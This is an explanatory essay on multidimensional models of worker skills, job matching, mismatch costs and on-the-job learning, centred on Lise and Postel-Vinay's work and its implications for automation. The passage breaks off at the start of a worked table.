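# Multidimensional Skills, Job Matching and Learning on the Job, and What They Imply for Automated Work

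## Why one number cannot describe a worker's skill

For most of the subject's modern history, labour economists have described a worker's productive ability with one number, usually years of schooling. A smaller group of researchers uses a skill vector, which is a list of numbers giving the worker's level in each of several skills, such as cognitive, manual and interpersonal. They describe a job by its skill requirements, the level of each skill that the job calls for. *Multidimensional Skills, Sorting, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Lise and Postel-Vinay, 2017) presents the central model of this kind, in which workers search for jobs and gain or lose skills depending on what their jobs use.

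### Two workers and two jobs

Lise and Postel-Vinay open with a worker who is very good at abstract problems and inept with tools, and another with the opposite profile. Which of them is more skilled? In an invented example, each worker has a cognitive score and a manual score from 0 to 10. A design office weights cognitive skill at 0.8 and manual skill at 0.2, and a repair workshop reverses these weights. A worker's output is the weighted sum of the two scores, so Anna, who has 8 for cognitive skill and 2 for manual skill, produces 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 in the office.

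| Worker | Cognitive | Manual | Output in the office | Output in the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Ben | 3 | 7 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Clara | 9 | 8 | 8.8 | 8.2 |

Anna and Ben both average 5 when their skills are weighted equally, but equal weights are arbitrary. Which of them ranks higher depends on how much weight the job gives to cognitive skill. Anna ranks higher if it counts for more than half, and Ben does if it counts for less.

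Clara is a harder case for the vector view because she is better than the others at everything, so a single number can rank her first. But an employer cannot use that number to decide which job to give her. If Clara and Ben fill the two jobs, total output is 15.0 with Clara in the office and 12.0 with Clara in the workshop. If Clara works with Anna instead, Clara should take the workshop (15.0 against 12.0), even though she is a better designer than Anna. The reason is comparative advantage, which means having a larger relative advantage over other workers, or a smaller relative disadvantage, in one kind of work than in others. Anna produces more than twice as much in the office as in the workshop, whereas Clara produces about the same in either.

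One number would be enough if workers differed only in general efficiency, which scales output equally in every job. Someone with scores of 4 and 1 would then produce exactly half as much as Anna in every job. Real workers presumably also differ in specialised skills, whose value depends on the job. Lise and Postel-Vinay's model therefore gives workers both general and specialised skills.

### Human capital as a single quantity

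The older view has a good deal going for it. Jacob Mincer and Gary Becker developed human capital theory in the 1950s and 1960s around the idea that education and training make people more productive and that employers pay for the difference. The standard way to test it is the Mincer equation, which Deming and Silliman (2025), in *Skills and human capital in the labor market*, write as

ln Y = α + β · Schooling + f(Experience) + ε,

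where Y is a person's earnings and β is roughly the proportional gain from one more year of education. Thousands of studies put that gain between 5 and 15 percent, with an average near 10. Few relationships in social science are as stable. A set of graduate lecture notes, *Lectures in Labor Economics*, gives the name "Becker view" to the position that one stock of knowledge or skill, h, can stand for all of this, and calls the general approach of treating human capital as whatever raises productivity "for most practical purposes quite sufficient". The same notes set beside it a view named after the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued for multiple intelligences, on which mental and physical abilities are separate things.

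Economists still treat skill as a single stock partly for convenience. Deming and Silliman point out that this keeps the main models of wage inequality tractable, and they can list only a few papers that estimate models with a vector of skills. The other reason is that surveys record schooling but seldom record skills. Woessmann (2024) objects in *Skills and Earnings* that years of schooling measure an input to learning and are a poor measure of what the person can do as a result.

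Besides ignoring comparative advantage, treating skill as a single stock ignores that different skills have separate prices. According to Deming and Silliman, the earnings return to cognitive skills has fallen since 2000 in the United States, Sweden and Finland, while the return to social skills and traits such as conscientiousness has grown. Woessmann regards the American decline in the return to cognitive skills as moderate and as an exception internationally, but also finds that returns to social skills have tended to rise. In both accounts, returns to the two kinds of skill have changed differently, which a single stock with a single price cannot reproduce.

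The other gap concerns learning. In the classic account by Yoram Ben-Porath, a worker divides each year between earning and investing in skill, and the stock evolves as

h(next year) = h + α(s · h)^θ,

where s is the share of time the worker invests, α is how efficiently the worker learns, and θ governs how quickly the returns to investment tail off. Some later versions let the stock depreciate. As long as there is only one stock, though, a worker's skill as a whole goes up or down, and one skill cannot grow while another fades. Deming and Silliman describe two extensions of the model, one by Sanders and Taber and one by Adda and Dustmann, that replace the single stock with several skills. Lise and Postel-Vinay think it likely that workers improve the skills they use regularly and lose some of those they use little, so that one year of work can push two skills in opposite directions. Suppose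 Anna spends a few years in the workshop and moves from (8, 2) to (7, 3). Her average is still 5. Yet her output in the workshop has risen from 3.2 to 3.8, and if she went back to the office she would produce 6.2 instead of 6.8.

### Choosing which skill to sell

The idea that people hold several skills and choose which of them to sell goes back to a 1951 article by the economist A. D. Roy, who imagined a community in which everyone either fishes or hunts rabbits. Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, sets out the modern version. Person i could earn a log wage of

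w = μ₁ + ε₁ by fishing, or w = μ₀ + ε₀ by hunting,

where each μ is the population average for that occupation and each ε is how far the person's own skill departs from it. An income-maximiser fishes when ε₁ − ε₀ exceeds μ₀ − μ₁. Only the gap between the person's own two skills enters the decision, so the best fisher in the community will hunt if her edge at hunting is large enough.

Because of this self-selection, hunters are often, but not always, better than average at hunting. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the spread of fishing and hunting skill in the population and ρ the correlation between them. If both skills follow a normal distribution, hunters are above average at hunting only when ρ is below σ₀/σ₁. Suppose fishing skill varies twice as much as hunting skill and the correlation is 0.8. The ratio is then 0.5, so hunters are worse than average at hunting, because people who are good at both have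 gone fishing, where being good makes more difference. The matching condition for fishers is that ρ is below σ₁/σ₀. The two conditions cannot both fail, because one of the ratios is always at least 1 and a correlation cannot exceed 1. The average wage in an occupation is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer would earn there, which makes it harder to advise workers on where to move.

Heckman (2021), in *Generalized Roy Model*, writes the wage as W = π′S, where π lists the prices of skills and S lists the worker's skills. In Roy's own setting, however, each occupation rewards only one skill. Autor gives the example of a great ballroom dancer who is also a great economist, and who is paid nothing for the economics while working as a dancer.

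### Jobs that use the same skills in different proportions

Most jobs draw on several skills at once, and Edward Lazear built a theory on that. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, writes a worker's potential earnings at firm i as

yᵢ = λᵢA + (1 − λᵢ)B,

where A and B are the worker's two skills and λᵢ is the weight that firm i puts on the first. (The table above uses this formula, with λ at 0.8 for the office and 0.2 for the workshop.) Lazear wanted to explain why earnings rise so much with time spent at one employer. The textbook answer was that workers pick up skills of use only to that employer, but the usual examples, such as knowing where the restrooms are, seemed far too feeble to account for estimates of that size. Some economists think the estimates themselves are too high.

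Lazear's alternative needs no firm-specific skills at all. A Silicon Valley start-up that sells tax software wants managers who know some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Plenty of other firms use each of these, and hardly any use all of them in the same amounts. A manager who leaves will probably find a job that wastes part of what she knows. In the two-skill version, moving from firm 1 to firm 2 costs

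(λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B).

If Anna leaves the office for a firm that weights her skills equally, she loses 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If she also had an offer from a firm whose λ is 0.7, she would take it and lose only 0.6. So the damage from losing a job depends on the worker, on how many suitable employers there are, and on how hard they are to find.

Workers who are sure of staying in a job train for the weights it places on each skill, while those who may leave train for a blend of those weights and the market's average. Dismissed workers usually lose the most if they expected to stay and their employer wanted an unusual mix of skills. Someone who never expected to stay may even gain from dismissal, because they trained for the wider market.

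In Lazear's model, a skill's weight is the value of each extra unit of that skill, however much the worker already has. The skill requirements in Lise and Postel-Vinay's model are instead levels that a worker can fall short of or exceed.

### Skills and tasks

Roy and Lazear described workers who choose among jobs, but neither theory includes machines. To account for machines, economists turned to the task view of production. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing various tasks. The distinction matters only when the tasks done by people with given skills can change.

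In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane applied the approach empirically to computers. They argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules, whether cognitive or manual, and complement workers in problem-solving and complex communication. In 2011, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor generalized the idea. They placed all tasks on a line from 0 to 1 in order of complexity, and assumed that high-skill workers have a comparative advantage over middle-skill workers in more complex tasks, and that middle-skill workers have the same advantage over low-skill workers. Competition then divides the line at two points. Low-skill workers do the tasks below the first point, middle-skill workers do those in between, and high-skill workers do those above the second. At each point, the two neighbouring groups can do the task at equal cost.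 When machines can do some of these tasks more cheaply, the workers who did them have to move to tasks that suit them less well.

This framework has many tasks but only three skill levels, ranked from low to high. Woessmann notes that researchers describe tasks in detail but still measure workers' skills by their degrees. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) takes a more flexible approach, dropping the ranking and letting each group of workers have its own pattern of comparative advantage. In its application to US data, though, it defines the groups by education, age, gender, race and place of birth. A skill vector also gives a reason why one worker is relatively good at a task and another is not.

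It is less clear how many skills the vector should include. Woessmann separates basic skills, which fall into a few families, from applied ones, such as using a particular piece of software, which are practically endless. Including three skills is a compromise. Deming and Silliman have a deeper reservation. They think some of the most valuable skills lie in deciding which tasks to do and whether to work with others, and a list of how productive a worker is at given tasks does not obviously capture those skills.

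### Sorting, mismatch and search frictions

An extra point of cognitive skill adds 0.8 to output in the design office and 0.2 in the workshop. This is an example of complementarity, which means that a skill adds more to output in a job that requires more of it. Complementarity is why total output is higher with Anna in the office and Ben in the workshop (13.0) than with the two swapped (7.0). Sorting is the pattern of which workers hold which jobs. It is positive in a skill when workers with more of that skill hold jobs that require more of it. With several skills, sorting can be positive in one and weak or negative in another.

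Mismatch is the gap between a worker's skills and a job's requirements, measured separately for each skill. Suppose a job requires 6 in cognitive skill and 4 in manual skill. Anna, with her original scores of 8 and 2, is over-qualified in the first and under-qualified in the second. But her scores and the job's requirements both average 5, so comparing only the averages would make her look like a perfect fit.

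Lise and Postel-Vinay attribute mismatch between workers and jobs to search frictions. Job offers arrive only occasionally, and not always from the best-suited employer, so people accept a tolerable job and keep looking. If every worker could see every job and take any of them immediately, people would go straight to the best one available to them, and Lise and Postel-Vinay argue that mismatch would then be hard even to define. Fatih Guvenen and colleagues instead attribute mismatch to workers' imperfect knowledge of their own abilities.

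The distinction between skills and tasks matters in practice because of automation, in which a machine takes over a task that a worker used to perform. In Autor's example, machines at airports took over issuing boarding passes and assigning seats, and computers also helped gate agents find alternative flights for stranded passengers. The second change is augmentation, because it makes the agents more productive at a task they still perform. Both changes affected which tasks the agents could use their skills on, at that employer and perhaps at others, but did not immediately change the skills themselves. If software takes over most of the calculation in the design office, Anna's skill scores are still 8 and 2, and whether she should stay depends on what work remains there and which other employers want that combination. Ben has the same average but would need different advice. If Anna takes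 a job in the workshop, her cognitive skill may begin to fade, making it harder to go back the longer she waits.

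## Measuring what workers can do and what jobs require

Anna's and Ben's scores are made up, and no survey records such scores for real workers. Lise and Postel-Vinay construct them from an American government database that describes occupations and an American survey that began following a group of young people in 1979. Much of what their model implies about mismatch depends on these scores, because we can call a worker under-qualified or over-qualified for a job only if both are measured on the same scale.

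### From occupation ratings to skill requirements

The database is O*NET (Occupational Information Network), which the North Carolina Department of Commerce develops and the US Department of Labor sponsors. It contains ratings of more than 970 occupations on 277 descriptors. Workers in each occupation provide some of the ratings, and occupation analysts provide the rest. Lise and Postel-Vinay keep the more than 200 descriptors that cover skills, abilities, knowledge, work activities and work context. They drop job interests, work values and work styles, which are harder to interpret as skill requirements.

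Lise and Postel-Vinay condense the job descriptors using principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping variables with a few weighted combinations, called components, that preserve as much of the variation as possible. They keep the first three components. Each component can mix descriptors of every kind and has no obvious meaning, so they recombine the three into indices of cognitive, manual and interpersonal requirements. They choose the recombination so that mathematics depends only on the cognitive index, mechanical knowledge only on the manual index, and social perceptiveness only on the interpersonal index.

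In matrix form, let M hold the ratings, with a row for each occupation and a column for each descriptor. The analysis gives

M = FL + U,

where F holds each occupation's scores on the three components, L holds the weight of each component in each descriptor, and U is what the components leave out. For any invertible 3 × 3 matrix T,

FL = (FT)(T⁻¹L),

so the new scores FT fit the data exactly as well as the old ones. Lise and Postel-Vinay set T equal to the three columns of L that belong to the chosen descriptors. In the new weights, each of those descriptors has a 1 on its own index and a 0 on the other two.

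For example, suppose there are two components, where P₁ captures how demanding an occupation is overall and P₂ captures whether its demands are more bookish than practical. If the mathematics rating is P₁ + P₂ and the mechanical rating is P₁ − P₂, then P₁ + P₂ becomes the cognitive index and P₁ − P₂ becomes the manual index. A third descriptor, blueprint reading, might equal P₁ + 0.2P₂, which is the same as 0.6 × cognitive + 0.4 × manual. The more common method assigns each descriptor to one skill in advance and averages the descriptors for each skill, so blueprint reading would have to count as wholly cognitive or wholly manual. Lise and Postel-Vinay avoid that method because most descriptors could plausibly belong to two or more skills.

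Their approach puts a lot of weight on the three chosen descriptors, however. It follows from the algebra that the manual index is simply the part of an occupation's mechanical-knowledge rating that the three components can reproduce, rescaled. The scores for a few occupations, which include the highest and lowest on each index, show the effect:

| Occupation | Cognitive | Manual | Interpersonal |
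|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 1 | 0.755 | 0.692 |
| Preventive medicine physicians | 0.658 | 0.410 | 1 |
| Aircraft mechanics | 0.613 | 1 | 0.318 |
| Metal and plastic moulding machine operators | 0.302 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Telemarketers | 0.147 | 0 | 0.330 |
| Graders and sorters of farm products | 0 | 0.138 | 0.058 |

Physicists have a higher manual requirement than moulding machine operators, and people who sort farm produce have almost none. "Manual" here seems closer to understanding machinery than to dexterity or stamina.

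The last step is to rescale each index linearly so that it runs from 0 to 1, which keeps the gaps between occupations in proportion. Other researchers often convert scores to ranks, which puts every occupation at the same distance from its neighbours. In cognitive requirements, preventive medicine physicians are only 0.045 above aircraft mechanics but 0.342 below physicists. Ranking would make these two gaps equal if no other occupations fell between the three. Lise and Postel-Vinay use linear rescaling because they expect the distance between occupations to contain useful information. Their model relies on that distance, since the loss from a mismatch depends on its size.

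### From test scores to worker skills

The data on workers come from the 1979 National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (NLSY79). Its participants took the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), a set of ten aptitude tests. Lise and Postel-Vinay add scores on the Rotter scale, which measures how far people believe their own actions determine what happens to them (their "locus of control"), and the Rosenberg self-esteem scale. They also include three measures of criminal and anti-social behaviour, and use weight and body mass index as measures of health.

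Education enters indirectly. O*NET records how much education each occupation requires, so Lise and Postel-Vinay calculate the average cognitive, manual and interpersonal requirements at each level of education and attach those averages to workers who reached that level. They then extract and recombine three components as before, choosing measures that resemble the ones they chose for jobs:

| Skill | Measure that fixes the job's index | Measure that fixes the worker's index |
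|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Mathematics | ASVAB mathematics knowledge |
| Manual | Mechanical knowledge | ASVAB automotive and shop information |
| Interpersonal | Social perceptiveness | Rosenberg self-esteem |

No test measures general efficiency. The model infers it from wages, and relates it to schooling, initial skills and experience.

Comparing workers' scores with jobs' scores is harder. A worker's 0.6 comes from a test and a job's 0.6 comes from an occupation rating, so the two may not represent the same amount of skill. Lise and Postel-Vinay address this by raising each job requirement to a power that they estimate along with the rest of the model. For example, a power of 2 would turn a measured requirement of 0.5 into 0.25. But 0 and 1 stay the same under any power, so the ends of the scale remain fixed by assumption. In a 2018 version of the work, Lise and Postel-Vinay observe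 that people entering the labour market seem to have much more cognitive and interpersonal skill than most jobs require. That excess may be partly real and partly a result of the scales.

The sample consists of 1,770 men (an appendix to the same 2017 draft gives 1,840). Lise and Postel-Vinay exclude anyone who was ever in the military and drop the extra ethnic-minority and poor respondents whom the survey over-sampled. They record each man's employment, earnings and occupation weekly, starting in the first week after he leaves full-time education. The records cover up to 30 years, but Lise and Postel-Vinay use only the first 15 for estimation because people who stayed in school longer enter work later, which leaves too many of the less educated in the final years of the data.

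They also stop following anyone who goes 18 months without a job, on the grounds that he has lost his attachment to the labour force. This rule is reasonable for studying ordinary careers but less helpful for studying automation, because some workers who lose their jobs to machines will be out of work for that long, and their skills have the most time to fade. The absence of women is also a serious limitation.

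In a descriptive regression on about 232,000 observations from this sample, with controls for schooling, experience and tenure, all three requirements are associated with higher weekly earnings. The coefficient is 0.66 for cognitive, 0.38 for interpersonal and 0.25 for manual requirements. In the 2018 version, regressions with the new indices account for 38 percent of the variation in log wages, compared with 34 percent for an existing set of task measures, and using both together adds almost nothing.

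### What the scores miss

O*NET describes occupations, so it assigns the same requirements to every accountant's job. But *Human Capital in Context* (Choi and Milone, 2026) cites work by David Deming and Lisa Kahn that found large differences in the skills employers ask for within the same occupation and local labour market. To measure how much the employer matters, Choi and Milone trained a neural network on the careers of 101 million workers and descriptions of 8.4 million firms. The network gives each worker and each firm a vector of numbers, and their fit is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. It learns only from how long jobs last, on the theory that bad matches end sooner.

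Differences between workers and differences between firms together account for 73 percent of the variation in this measure of fit, and the other 27 percent is specific to the pairing of worker and firm. Workers also earn about 1.3 percent more for each 0.1 of extra fit, in a regression that controls for everything constant about the worker and the firm. Choi and Milone argue that occupation-level measures miss the pair-specific part by construction. That is true for someone who could do the same job at two firms, but less clearly true for someone who changes both occupation and employer, because an occupation-level measure would register part of that change. How long a match lasts is also an imperfect guide to its quality, as they acknowledge, because people stay in poor matches when moving is costly and leave excellent ones when they succeed. Still, Lise and Postel-Vinay's data probably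 miss a good deal of mismatch, and some apparent mismatch may disappear once the employer is known. An occupation's score also averages over the tasks within it, which is why some research on AI rates the skill that each task requires.

The second weakness is that the survey measures skills only at the start of a career. After that, the model calculates a worker's skills from the starting values, the jobs he has held and an assumed rule for learning and forgetting. Lise and Postel-Vinay use the jobs that workers later accept to estimate how quickly they learn and forget, since a man whose manual skill has faded should turn down jobs he would once have taken. The method is ingenious, but there is no later test score to check it against, and any error in the starting scores carries forward.

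Interpersonal skill has the weakest measure of the three. Self-esteem is a person's opinion of their own worth, while social perceptiveness, which fixes the job's interpersonal index, concerns other people. Woessmann classes self-esteem and locus of control as personality traits, separate from social skills, and cites evidence that these two traits are hard to tell apart. The NLSY79 also measures locus of control with a version of the Rotter scale shortened to four questions.

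The same survey allows a better measure of interpersonal skill. Deming's measure, as Woessmann describes it, combines how sociable people say they are now and were at age six, how many clubs they joined in high school and whether they played sports there. It predicts higher wages even among people with the same cognitive, Rotter and Rosenberg scores, so it must pick up something that those scores miss. In Lise and Postel-Vinay's own data, the interpersonal requirement of a man's first job has a correlation of 0.55 with his cognitive score and only 0.27 with his interpersonal score. This is partly because jobs that need social skill tend to need cognitive skill too, but one would expect a good measure of interpersonal skill to correlate more strongly with the requirement. The model's conclusions about interpersonal skill therefore deserve less confidence than its conclusions about cognitive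 skill.

### How many skills are enough?

Lise and Postel-Vinay chose three skills in advance. *The Worker-Job Surplus* (Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay, 2020) develops a way to select skills from the data. It starts from the match surplus, which is the value of a worker and a job together minus the value of the worker being unemployed. People who move directly from one job to another usually move to a higher surplus, so their moves show which characteristics matter.

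Take two workers with equal cognitive skill, in jobs with equal cognitive requirements, who differ in manual skill and whose jobs differ in manual requirements. If only the cognitive dimension mattered, they would accept the same offers and change jobs at the same rate. If their rates differ, something manual must affect the surplus. In general, the test explains the monthly rate of job changes, τ, with

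τ = α + Σβₖxₖ + Σγⱼyⱼ + ΣΣδₖⱼxₖyⱼ + ε,

where x and y are the worker's and the job's characteristics. A statistical criterion that penalises extra variables then decides which terms to keep. The β and δ terms are the important ones for sorting. If everybody ranked jobs in the same order, the chance of leaving a given job would depend on the job and not on the worker. Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay prove that when several worker characteristics do matter in this way, no single index can replace them.

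They applied the test to a US household survey with about 896,000 monthly observations from 2009 to 2013. They reduced 130 O*NET descriptors to ten components and added workplace size. The procedure kept four job characteristics: routine cognitive requirements, the need to persuade people, long hours and workplace size. For workers, it kept the matching cognitive and interpersonal skills, tolerance for long hours, and two manual skills, roughly dexterity and strength. A single index therefore cannot adequately describe workers or jobs, and workers with different skills climb different job ladders.

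The rejection of a single skill index is more convincing than the particular list of skills. Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay had to infer workers' skills from their degrees and training, so someone with an economics degree gets the skills O*NET lists for economists. They left out people with neither, which raised the share of the sample with a bachelor's degree from 29 to 56 percent. They think this is why manual requirements dropped out on the job side. Non-routine cognitive skill dropped out too, probably because it goes with long hours. The test also assumes that job offers reach all workers at the same rate, or at rates that differ only because some workers choose to search harder.

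*Multi-Dimensional Matching in Market Design* (Aldridge, 2026) argues, by contrast, that a single dimension is often a good enough approximation. In its setting, people report how much they value each feature of a school, course or job. Aldridge's method ranks both sides of the market along the single direction in which the options differ most, then pairs them in order. If σ₁² and σ₂² measure the variation along the strongest and second-strongest directions, the proportional loss of welfare is of the order of σ₂²/σ₁². In her simulations, the method achieves 99 percent of the best possible welfare and runs about a thousand times faster than direct optimisation.

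This shortcut works when one direction dominates. Aldridge assumes that one does, but does not test this on labour-market data, and Lise and Postel-Vinay's figures suggest that it does not hold for jobs. Among the first jobs in their sample, cognitive requirements have a correlation of 0.64 with interpersonal requirements and 0.32 with manual ones, while manual and interpersonal requirements have a correlation of −0.34. If the three requirements have equal variance, these correlations imply that the strongest direction accounts for about 55 percent of the variation and the next for about 41 percent. The ratio σ₂²/σ₁² is then roughly 0.75, far too high for the shortcut to be safe. Workers' initial skills are closer to one-dimensional, with the first two directions accounting for about 59 and 23 percent of the variation, because people who score well on one skill tend to score well on the others.

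Aldridge has a point that the number is low. Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay call their result "relatively sparse" because a handful of the 130 characteristics was enough to explain who moves. Three skills look like a defensible number for the broad question of which kinds of worker suit which kinds of job, although the three that Lise and Postel-Vinay picked may not be the best ones.

### Online profiles and adult skill tests

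Newer data can describe workers in much finer detail. In *Multidimensional Skills as a Measure of Human Capital*, Dorn, Schoner and colleagues (2024) collected the skills that 8.75 million US college graduates listed on LinkedIn in 2019. They grouped these skills into 48 clusters, such as "legal research, legal writing", and divided the clusters into general, occupation-specific and managerial skills. The number of skills listed rises with age and then levels off, much as earnings do. Older workers also list a larger share of specific and managerial skills, which fits the idea that people learn these at work.

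The listed skills account for more of the variation in earnings than detailed records of education and experience do. But the earnings are estimated from job title, employer and location, so the finding is mainly about who holds well-paid jobs, rather than who earns more within a job. The lists also show only which skills people claim, not how proficient they are, so they can't be compared with the skill level a job requires. Some people claim skills more readily than others, though Dorn and colleagues found that young men and women in the same occupation list about the same number. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (2026), another study of LinkedIn profiles, warns that listed skills may partly be signalling and that the site over-represents highly skilled workers.

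A gap between men's and women's skills opens up later. In a 2025 version of the study, Dorn and colleagues calculate that the shorter working hours associated with motherhood can fully account for women's slower growth in skills. If that is right, how fast people learn on the job depends on their hours as well as on what the job requires. The effect of hours is hard to study in a sample of men.

Adult skill surveys have the opposite strengths. The OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) tests people directly, at all stages of working life and on the same scale across countries. Woessmann reports that among prime-age workers, a numeracy score one standard deviation higher is associated with earnings 28 percent higher in the United States and 23 percent higher on average across the 32 participating countries. These figures are larger than those from surveys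 that follow young people into their first jobs, so early-career data like Lise and Postel-Vinay's may understate the lifetime value of cognitive skill. PIAAC does not test manual skill, and because it tests different people at different ages, it cannot show whether a particular person's skills grew or faded in a particular job.

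## How skill gaps reduce output and how skills change on the job

Lise and Postel-Vinay need a rule for how much a worker with given skills produces in a given job. They also need a rule for how the job changes those skills, because they have no later test scores to measure the change. Their August 2017 draft has both rules in a simple form, and the article they published in 2020 adds to the first.

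### What a shortfall costs

In the 2017 draft, Lise and Postel-Vinay write the output of a worker with skills x in a job with requirements y as

output = E × [φ(y) − Σ κₖ · max(yₖ − xₖ, 0)²].

E is the worker's general efficiency. φ(y) is the job's basic productivity, which is what someone with an E of 1 would produce if they met every requirement. It rises with each requirement, so more demanding jobs are inherently more productive. The sum runs over cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill. For each skill k in which the worker falls short, output drops by the square of the shortfall times a coefficient κₖ, which measures how damaging a shortfall in that skill is. Output doesn't drop for skills in which the worker meets or exceeds the requirement.

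Lost output grows with the square of the skill shortfall. The draft's estimate of κ for cognitive skill is 3,188.5, so a shortfall of 0.01 reduces output by 0.3 units, a shortfall of 0.1 by 31.9 and a shortfall of 0.2 by 127.5. A mid-range job has a basic productivity of a little over 200. Someone who is 0.3 short in cognitive skill would have negative output in that job, so no employer would hire them for it.

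However, workers produce the most in jobs that require slightly more skill than they have, rather than in perfect matches. An extra 0.01 of cognitive requirement adds about 1.2 to basic productivity, which is more than the first 0.01 of shortfall subtracts. If αₖ is the gain in basic productivity per unit of requirement, output is highest where αₖ equals the marginal loss, 2κₖ(yₖ − xₖ). The best job's requirement is therefore αₖ/(2κₖ) above the worker's own skill, or about 0.02 for cognitive skill, 0.06 for manual and 0.15 for interpersonal. Lise and Postel-Vinay also find that everyone would ideally be slightly under-qualified in every skill when they include what workers learn.

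The penalties for different skills add up, so an excess of one skill cannot make up for a shortage of another. This is a stronger assumption than Lazear's formula makes, where output is a weighted sum of skills and a manager who is weak in tax law can compensate by being a superb programmer. General efficiency does not fill the gap either, because it multiplies basic productivity and penalties alike, so it does not affect which job suits a worker best.

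Lise and Postel-Vinay estimate the size of the penalty but assume its shape. *Composite Sorting* (2023), which has a single skill and a single measure of job difficulty, assumes the opposite shape, in which each further step away from a good match costs less than the one before. It ties the cost per unit of mismatch to an investment that grows with the gap. The total cost of a shortfall is then the gap raised to the power η/(1 + η), which is below 1 because η is a positive constant.

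For example, suppose an employer can either put two workers in jobs that are each 0.1 too hard, or match one perfectly and put the other in a job that is 0.2 too hard. With squared penalties, the total penalty (leaving out κ) is 0.02 for the first plan and 0.04 for the second, so spreading the mismatch is better. With η equal to 1, the penalty is the square root of the gap and the totals are 0.63 and 0.45, so concentrating the mismatch on a few people is better. The best way to place a large group of displaced workers therefore depends on which penalty is closer to the truth.

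### Why too much skill also has a cost

In the 2017 draft, an over-qualified worker produces exactly as much as one whose skills match the job. Lise and Postel-Vinay add a separate cost, which reduces the worker's well-being and leaves output alone:

disutility = E × Σ ωₖ · max(xₖ − yₖ, 0)².

They describe it as a utility cost of being under-matched. This cost might be boredom or frustration, though their data measure neither.

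Without this cost, the degree of over-qualification would not affect whether a match goes ahead. If a job requires 0.2 in cognitive skill, two applicants who score 0.3 and 0.9 but have the same general efficiency would produce the same output. They would also have the same income if unemployed, because Lise and Postel-Vinay let that income depend only on general efficiency. The second applicant would lose far more skill by taking the job, but that loss matters only in later jobs, and under the model's rules for wage bargaining neither the worker nor the current employer takes it into account. So only the extra cost makes the match with the second applicant worth less than the match with the first.

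Over-qualification could just as well reduce output as be unpleasant for the worker. Lise and Postel-Vinay show that subtracting the same amount from production instead would leave the value of every match unchanged, so the same workers would end up in the same jobs. The two versions differ only in the wages they predict, so data on who works where cannot distinguish them. If over-qualification is unpleasant, the employer has to compensate the worker for it, and an over-qualified worker earns more than a well-matched colleague in the same job. If it reduces output, the over-qualified worker earns less than that colleague despite having more skill.

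In the 2018 version, Lise and Postel-Vinay add terms to the output function that make each skill complementary to the corresponding requirement. They estimate that this complementarity is about ten times stronger for cognitive skill than for the other skills. The simplest complementary term is a product, αₖₖ · xₖ · yₖ, with which an extra unit of skill adds αₖₖ · yₖ to output. The published article keeps this feature by assuming from the outset that over-qualified workers produce more than workers who just meet the requirements, though they still dislike being over-qualified. Letting extra skill raise output seems more realistic than the earlier version, in which a brilliant accountant and an adequate one produced the same output.

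### A rule for learning and forgetting

Lise and Postel-Vinay assume that each skill moves towards the level the job requires, at a speed proportional to the remaining gap:

dxₖ/dt = γₖ · (yₖ − xₖ).

The rate γₖ differs between skills. Each skill also has one rate for under-qualified workers, who are learning, and another for over-qualified workers, who are forgetting. General efficiency grows at a constant rate whether or not the person is working.

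The requirement y stays fixed for as long as the worker holds the job, so the gap d = y − x changes only because x does, and dd/dt = −γd. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially:

d(t) = d(0) · e^(−γt), or equivalently x(t) = y − (y − x(0)) · e^(−γt).

The half-life h is the time it takes for half the gap to disappear. Setting e^(−γh) = ½ gives

h = ln 2 / γ ≈ 0.693 / γ.

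In the draft's estimates, an under-qualified worker's cognitive skill adjusts toward the job's requirement at a rate of 0.008 a month, so the gap halves in 87 months, or a little over seven years. (Lise and Postel-Vinay report 7.5 years. The figures differ because the printed rate is rounded.) The penalty for a shortfall depends on the square of the gap, so it halves in half that time.

Lise and Postel-Vinay set every skill requirement to zero for unemployed workers, so all three skills decay towards zero: x(t) = x(0) · e^(−γt). The half-life is the same as for an over-qualified employee, but the loss is larger because the employee's skills fall only to the level the job requires. A worker therefore loses a skill as fast in a job that doesn't use it as in unemployment. Telemarketers, who have the lowest manual requirement in the data, would lose manual skill as fast as unemployed people.

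Inferring these rates from the jobs people accept would also depend on unemployment. In their formal argument, Lise and Postel-Vinay infer the rate of forgetting by comparing people who started with the same skills and found work after short and long spells without a job. They infer the rate of learning from people who first held a job above their skills, lost it, and later found another. The argument does not include a separate check of whether people forget at the same rate in an undemanding job as they do without a job, and the two rates could easily differ.

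The rule has other doubtful implications. Under it, nobody learns more than the job requires, so a perfectly matched worker stops improving in all three skills. Someone who is 0.2 short also learns twice as fast as someone who is 0.1 short, even though someone whose skills fall far short may learn very little. Lise and Postel-Vinay chose a linear rule partly because it lets them solve the model with explicit formulas.

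### Ten years in one job

Suppose a worker called Daniel has skills of 0.5 (cognitive), 0.6 (manual) and 0.3 (interpersonal), and takes an office job that requires 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. He is under-qualified in cognitive skill, over-qualified in manual skill and perfectly matched in interpersonal skill. With the draft's estimates, the job's basic productivity is

φ = 108.4 + 119.6 × 0.6 + 54.0 × 0.3 + 54.2 × 0.3 = 212.6.

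His cognitive shortfall of 0.1 reduces output by 3,188.5 × 0.1² = 31.9. His manual excess of 0.3 reduces his well-being by 207.5 × 0.3² = 18.7. The total loss of 50.6 is 24 percent of the job's basic productivity.

From then on his cognitive gap closes at 0.008 a month and his manual excess shrinks at 0.031 a month. After five years, or 60 months, the cognitive gap is 0.1 × e^(−0.48) = 0.062 and the manual excess is 0.3 × e^(−1.86) = 0.047. His interpersonal skill does not change. The table holds general efficiency at 1 throughout:

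| Years in the job | Cognitive skill | Manual skill | Lost output | Utility cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
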